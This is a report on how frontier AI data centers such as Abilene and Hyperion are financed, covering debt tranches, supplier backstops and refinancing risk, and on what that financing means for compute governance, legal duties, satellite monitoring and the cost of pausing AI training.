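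Epoch AI looked for signs of such a shortage in the finances of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, at a time when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly that amount of investment in debt: $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion for five data centers to hold chips for Anthropic. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped to an annual rate of more than $47 billion in May 2026. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing capacity.

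A special purpose vehicle borrows the money to buy the chips, then leases them to Anthropic for five years. The debt has three parts, or tranches. Investors in A1 and A2 have first claim on the vehicle's money, ahead of investors in B.

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
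| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits from sales of these chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the hardware. It then covers what A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. A2's interest rate is 2.75 percentage points lower than B's, a difference of $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this is the most Broadcom's backstop could be worth to investors, since A2's rate is also lower because it is repaid before B.

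Google plays a similar role for the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the five data centers and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay missed rent and assume the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. Lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to construction risk and the limits of Google's promise.

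The study is good evidence that money was available in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence about a withdrawal by lenders. Only the B tranche, 9% of the total, came from investors with no backstop from Broadcom or Google. The other 91% reflects lenders' trust in those two suppliers at least as much as their trust in Anthropic. The study also covers a single developer, whose revenue grew fivefold in five months, and the Michigan developer was struggling to raise money over much of the same period.

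Backstops may be hard to extend to much larger amounts of debt. Broadcom and its partners describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would take up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to backstop about $600 billion to provide the same proportion of support. Lenders would then have to judge whether Broadcom could honor that commitment, particularly as several AI developers might stop paying at the same time.

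Anthropic has since found another source of money in its November 2026 initial public offering, in which investors bought about $81 billion of its shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than all the debt Epoch AI traced, and it makes Anthropic less dependent on lenders as long as share prices hold up.

### Longer lead times

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected growth in computing capacity to slow even if investors remained willing. It argued that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars would fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, then wait to see what the resulting models earned before funding the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step takes longer than the last, because the work moves from buying chips to building data centers and power plants, and eventually chip factories, which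 take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time.

The analysis applies this to OpenAI, which had at least $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The delays add up from step to step and would push that date to about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

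The Anthropic deal counts against the assumption that investors wait for results. Its lenders committed the full amount before seeing what the chips would earn, and although they release the money in about 16 stages, those stages follow hardware deliveries. Growth in OpenAI's spending on computing has also sped up, to about threefold a year. The evidence better supports the physical part of the argument, since the larger Hyperion campus is taking much longer than Abilene to start operating. Epoch AI itself allows that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months, which would make the slowdown much smaller.

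The analysis is mainly about a developer's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought training runs could continue growing fivefold for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of that stock. It used figures from mid-2025, so that period ends by about mid-2027.

### Signs of strain

The most visible trouble at Blue Owl has been in two funds that lend to companies. Their investors asked to withdraw $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third, according to Reuters reports published by KSL (*Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases* and *Private credit roundup*). Much of this money is counted in more than one quarter, because the funds buy back only 5% of their shares each quarter and most third-quarter requests were resubmissions of earlier ones that the funds had not met. The percentages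 Reuters gives imply that the funds' shares are worth about $21 billion, so the third-quarter payout would be about $1.1 billion.

The withdrawals have no established connection to data centers. Reuters describes the funds as lenders to companies, with software a major part of the smaller fund, and does not mention data centers among their holdings. Blue Owl's stakes in Abilene and Hyperion are property holdings in a different part of its business. Its executives' concern about loans due around 2028 was also about software companies. The withdrawals could still affect data centers indirectly if a damaged reputation makes it harder for Blue Owl to raise new money of any kind. Its shares fell roughly 45% in the year to October, but it still managed $319 billion at the end of June, the same as in March.

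EconoTimes reports that the credit rating agency Moody's, in research dated October 27, 2026, pointed to a large volume of loans across many sectors that fall due in 2027–29. Moody's also warned that late construction, missing power or an unready tenant can delay a data center's income and make refinancing harder. A project whose loan matures before its rent begins would have to find a new lender while its building was still unfinished or idle.

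Refinancing risk varies by deal. The Michigan bonds are not due until 2045 and require no principal payments for six years, so PIMCO's insistence on long-term debt made that project more expensive but protected it from having to refinance in a bad market in 2028. Projects with short construction loans lack that protection. If one of them failed to refinance, its lenders would more likely take over a working data center than shut off its chips, so most of the lost computing capacity would come from unfinished sites and projects that never start.

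## What does this financing change for governing AI through its computing power?

Outside financing brings more companies into each data center project and produces more documents that outsiders can read. It does little to help governments learn what a developer is training, because the added companies own buildings and debt, and the legal duties in force in late 2026 apply to other companies. Debt would make a halt to AI training harder for companies with thin profits, but most of the cost of a halt would exist without the debt.

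### The case for compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases the case for compute governance on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip's owner can stop others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a finished model can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, few companies supply it. Nvidia designs over 90% of data center GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

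Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer computing power toward beneficial projects, and enforce rules against reckless ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules about how people use finished models would not be enough, because a copy of a model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, and thieves could steal it and run it where no regulator would notice.

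They also list weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips make a given ability cheaper to reach, some small specialized models could be dangerous, and strict controls would encourage evasion. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, or give too much power to whoever controls the chips. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Abilene and Hyperion are among the largest computing projects, so the argument for governing AI through computing power applies most strongly to them.

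The case for governing AI through chips does not extend to the lenders that finance data centers, because money is much easier to replace than chips. The Michigan project replaced Blue Owl within months, while ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. To limit computing power by restricting finance, a government would have to restrict nearly all lenders at once.

### What each party can see and stop

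The parties' roles suggest roughly what each could know and do. Their contracts may add rights that are not public.

| Role | Abilene | Hyperion | Can probably see | Can probably stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Banks led by JPMorgan | Bond investors, including PIMCO | Construction progress, rent, the tenant's finances | New lending; the tenancy, after a default |
| Landlord | Venture of Blue Owl's funds, Crusoe and a partner | Venture of Blue Owl's funds and Meta | Power supply, cooling, the tenant's identity | The tenancy, if the tenant breaks the lease |
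| Chip owner and cloud provider | Oracle | Meta | Number of chips, who uses them and when | Access to the chips |
| Developer | OpenAI | Meta | What it is training | Any training run |

A landlord can work out how much computing a site could do, which Sastry and colleagues distinguish from the computation a developer uses to train a model. At 35% utilization, the complete Abilene campus could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, in a little over three days. Blue Owl's venture can therefore be sure that its tenant has enough computing power to train a model that reaches the threshold, but not that the tenant is training one, because the same chips could be running ChatGPT.

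Oracle is in a better position to know because it runs the computing service. Even without looking at the data, it could tell a regulator how many chips OpenAI had used together and for how long. Hyperion will have no equivalent of Oracle, since Meta will run its own chips. A rule requiring cloud providers to report large training runs would therefore give a regulator a second source on OpenAI at Abilene, but not on Meta at Hyperion.

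American export officials have already dealt with this division of roles. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a January 2025 rule split an approval program for data centers in two because different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the systems and use the computing power. The government has since rescinded most of the rule.

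### Who has duties under the law

| Measure | Status | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | The model's provider |
| California's SB 53, for models above 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | The developer |
| US customer-identification proposal of 2024 | Proposed, not adopted | Cloud providers, for foreign customers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Would let the Commerce Department set rules on remote access |
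| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | None; reporting would be voluntary |
| US export rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Whoever exports or transfers the chips |

None of these measures places a duty on a company because it owns a data center building or has lent money for one.

The European and Californian thresholds identify which models need closer attention, and the companies that develop those models then have duties to meet. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress may override these state laws. A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let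 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Financing affects how many models such thresholds cover, but regulation would still be needed if investment stalled. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if the largest computing cluster then cost $200 billion. It projected 61 if investment stalled at $30 billion for the largest cluster and only one or two developers kept spending that much.

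Proposals to make American cloud providers identify their customers have made little progress. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the main one in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would have required providers to report any dealings with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). Commerce probably never completed it, since lawmakers were still proposing voluntary reporting in 2026. Even if it had, the rule would not have covered OpenAI's use of Abilene, because OpenAI is American.

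Congress then turned to Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS.

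BIS acted before either bill became law. It had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, which narrows that position, a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than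 a thousandth of Abilene's capacity. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold.

BIS (2026) says the rule is aimed at data centers in third countries, while Abilene and Hyperion are in the United States and serve American companies. The rule is more likely to matter for Blue Owl's chip loan to IREN, whose campus is in Canada. If IREN defaulted and the lenders took the chips and sold them to another operator in Canada, the sale would probably count as a transfer. The lenders would then need a license if they knew the buyer planned to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. A lender with a claim only on a building would not have this duty, because it would come from handling chips.

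### What outsiders can see

Anyone willing to buy satellite images can estimate a data center's size without its owner's help. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units around a building and estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

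The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.4 in about two and a half months, so an error of that size is tolerable for a regulator watching for new giant sites. Misidentifying equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch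 AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans.

Other documents help correct such mistakes. Data centers usually need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the permits often list the number of generators and their capacity. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at Abilene. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

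This kind of tracking gives long warning of where large sites will be, though the dates are rough. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Hyperion's first phase would open in January 2028, more than two years later. Epoch AI now expects it to open at the end of that year. The paper also forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW in July 2026, but in September the campus had only six buildings in service, or about 880 MW. At launch, the hub covered 13 sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch AI now puts its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It often cannot tell who uses a site, because cloud contracts are secret.

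OpenAI has promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials, publish its data center plans before construction begins and report on each project every year, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The company also wants legislators to limit other developers' use of such agreements. The promises exempt "competitively sensitive information", which could cover much of what a regulator would want to know about the chips. They mainly address local concerns such as noise, jobs and electricity costs, so they would not reveal what OpenAI trains or who would lose money if training stopped.

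Financial obligations are harder to see than buildings. The main terms of the Hyperion deal are public largely because Meta, as a listed company, must report to investors. Even so, Meta's balance sheet shows only about 5% of the maximum loss it discloses in the notes. The Abilene venture is private and has not confirmed the length of its lease. Officials considering a halt to training would know how many megawatts each campus uses, but they would have to ask the companies how a halt would affect the debt.

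### Would debt make a pause harder?

A company with loans to repay needs income from its data centers, so it may resist a pause more strongly than a company without debt. How much more depends on the debt's share of the cost of a pause. Leaving Hyperion completely idle for a year would cost nearly $14 billion in lost value and interest, but only 13% of that would be interest. Meta would lose the rest even if it had paid cash, mostly through the falling value of its own chips.

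Meta would also bear most of the loss on the buildings. Once the leases begin in 2029, it owes about $3.1 billion a year in rent for the first four years. If it then left, its guarantee would protect the bondholders. With thresholds of $22 billion, Meta could owe up to the difference between that amount and the buildings' price, so a halt that cut the price from $14 billion to $5 billion would raise the most it could owe from $8 billion to $17 billion. Blue Owl's funds, which rank behind the bondholders, could lose their equity. Meta's maximum exposure of $45.99 billion is less than six months of profit at its early 2026 rate, so a halt would hurt the company without threatening its survival. The four-year leases make a long halt easier for Meta than owning the buildings would, because it can hand them back.

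Two undisclosed terms could move the loss to bondholders. The lease might excuse Meta from paying rent if a government prohibits Meta's intended use of the campus, and the guarantee might not apply if Meta leaves because of government action. Bondholders are also less protected before the campus opens, because no rent is due yet and the guarantee covers only the period of operations. Public documents do not show whether Meta would have to finish and lease buildings that it could no longer use as planned.

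Much less is known about Abilene, where the first loss would fall on OpenAI or Oracle, depending on whether OpenAI must pay for computing it is not allowed to use. If OpenAI could stop paying and Oracle could not, Oracle would owe rent on eight buildings while its chips there, worth $21.4 billion at Epoch AI's rate, lost value. The Michigan lenders demanded that Oracle pay even for unused capacity, which suggests that its leases do not always require this. If Oracle could also stop paying, the loss would pass to Blue Owl's funds and then to the banks. Debt makes a pause harder in a chain like this, because one company's missed payment can cause the next company to default. It also spreads the possible losses to insurers and individual savers, who would then have their own reasons to oppose a pause.

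These losses would follow if the campuses went idle, but the campuses could keep serving users during a halt to training. Sastry and colleagues note that running models for all their users generally costs many times as much as training them. OpenAI could switch the chips it uses for training at Abilene to running existing models, and the rent would probably still be paid. But a sudden increase in chips for serving users could lower prices, and investors who had counted on better models would expect less revenue in later years.

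Keeping the campuses open would make a halt cheaper but harder to verify. Satellite images and power readings could not reliably distinguish a campus that serves users from one that trains models. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model being trained spends much of its time producing answers. Inspectors would need information from the chips or their operator, which at Hyperion is Meta. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor workloads without exposing their contents, and systems that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. They warn that some ideas for governing compute still need fundamental research.

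### Safety conditions in loans

Lenders could, in principle, require borrowers to meet AI safety standards. Many banks already attach environmental and social conditions to large project loans under a voluntary code called the Equator Principles. An AI version might require the developer to follow a published safety framework, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, mostly by choice.

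Public accounts of the Abilene and Hyperion deals mention no such condition, but the loan agreements are private. Banks do respond to non-financial risks. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reports that local opposition has made the largest lenders rethink how they manage data center risk but has not slowed their lending.

A safety condition would be hard to enforce at Abilene, because it would have to appear in the loan, in Oracle's lease and in Oracle's contract with OpenAI. At Hyperion, it would have to appear in fewer contracts, but the investors have already bought their bonds and cannot add terms now. The penalty would also be hard to set, because declaring a default over a safety breach could cost the lenders their own rent, while a milder penalty might be too small to matter. An extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on $27 billion is $67.5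 million a year, which Meta earned in about six hours in early 2026.

A single lender that demanded safety terms might also lose the deal, as Blue Owl did in Michigan over its financial terms. PIMCO could set conditions in that deal because few others wanted the bonds, so borrowers with few alternatives are the most likely to accept safety terms. Lenders would have more reason to ask for such terms if Congress let the government block unsafe models, because a developer whose main model was blocked might be unable to pay for its data centers.
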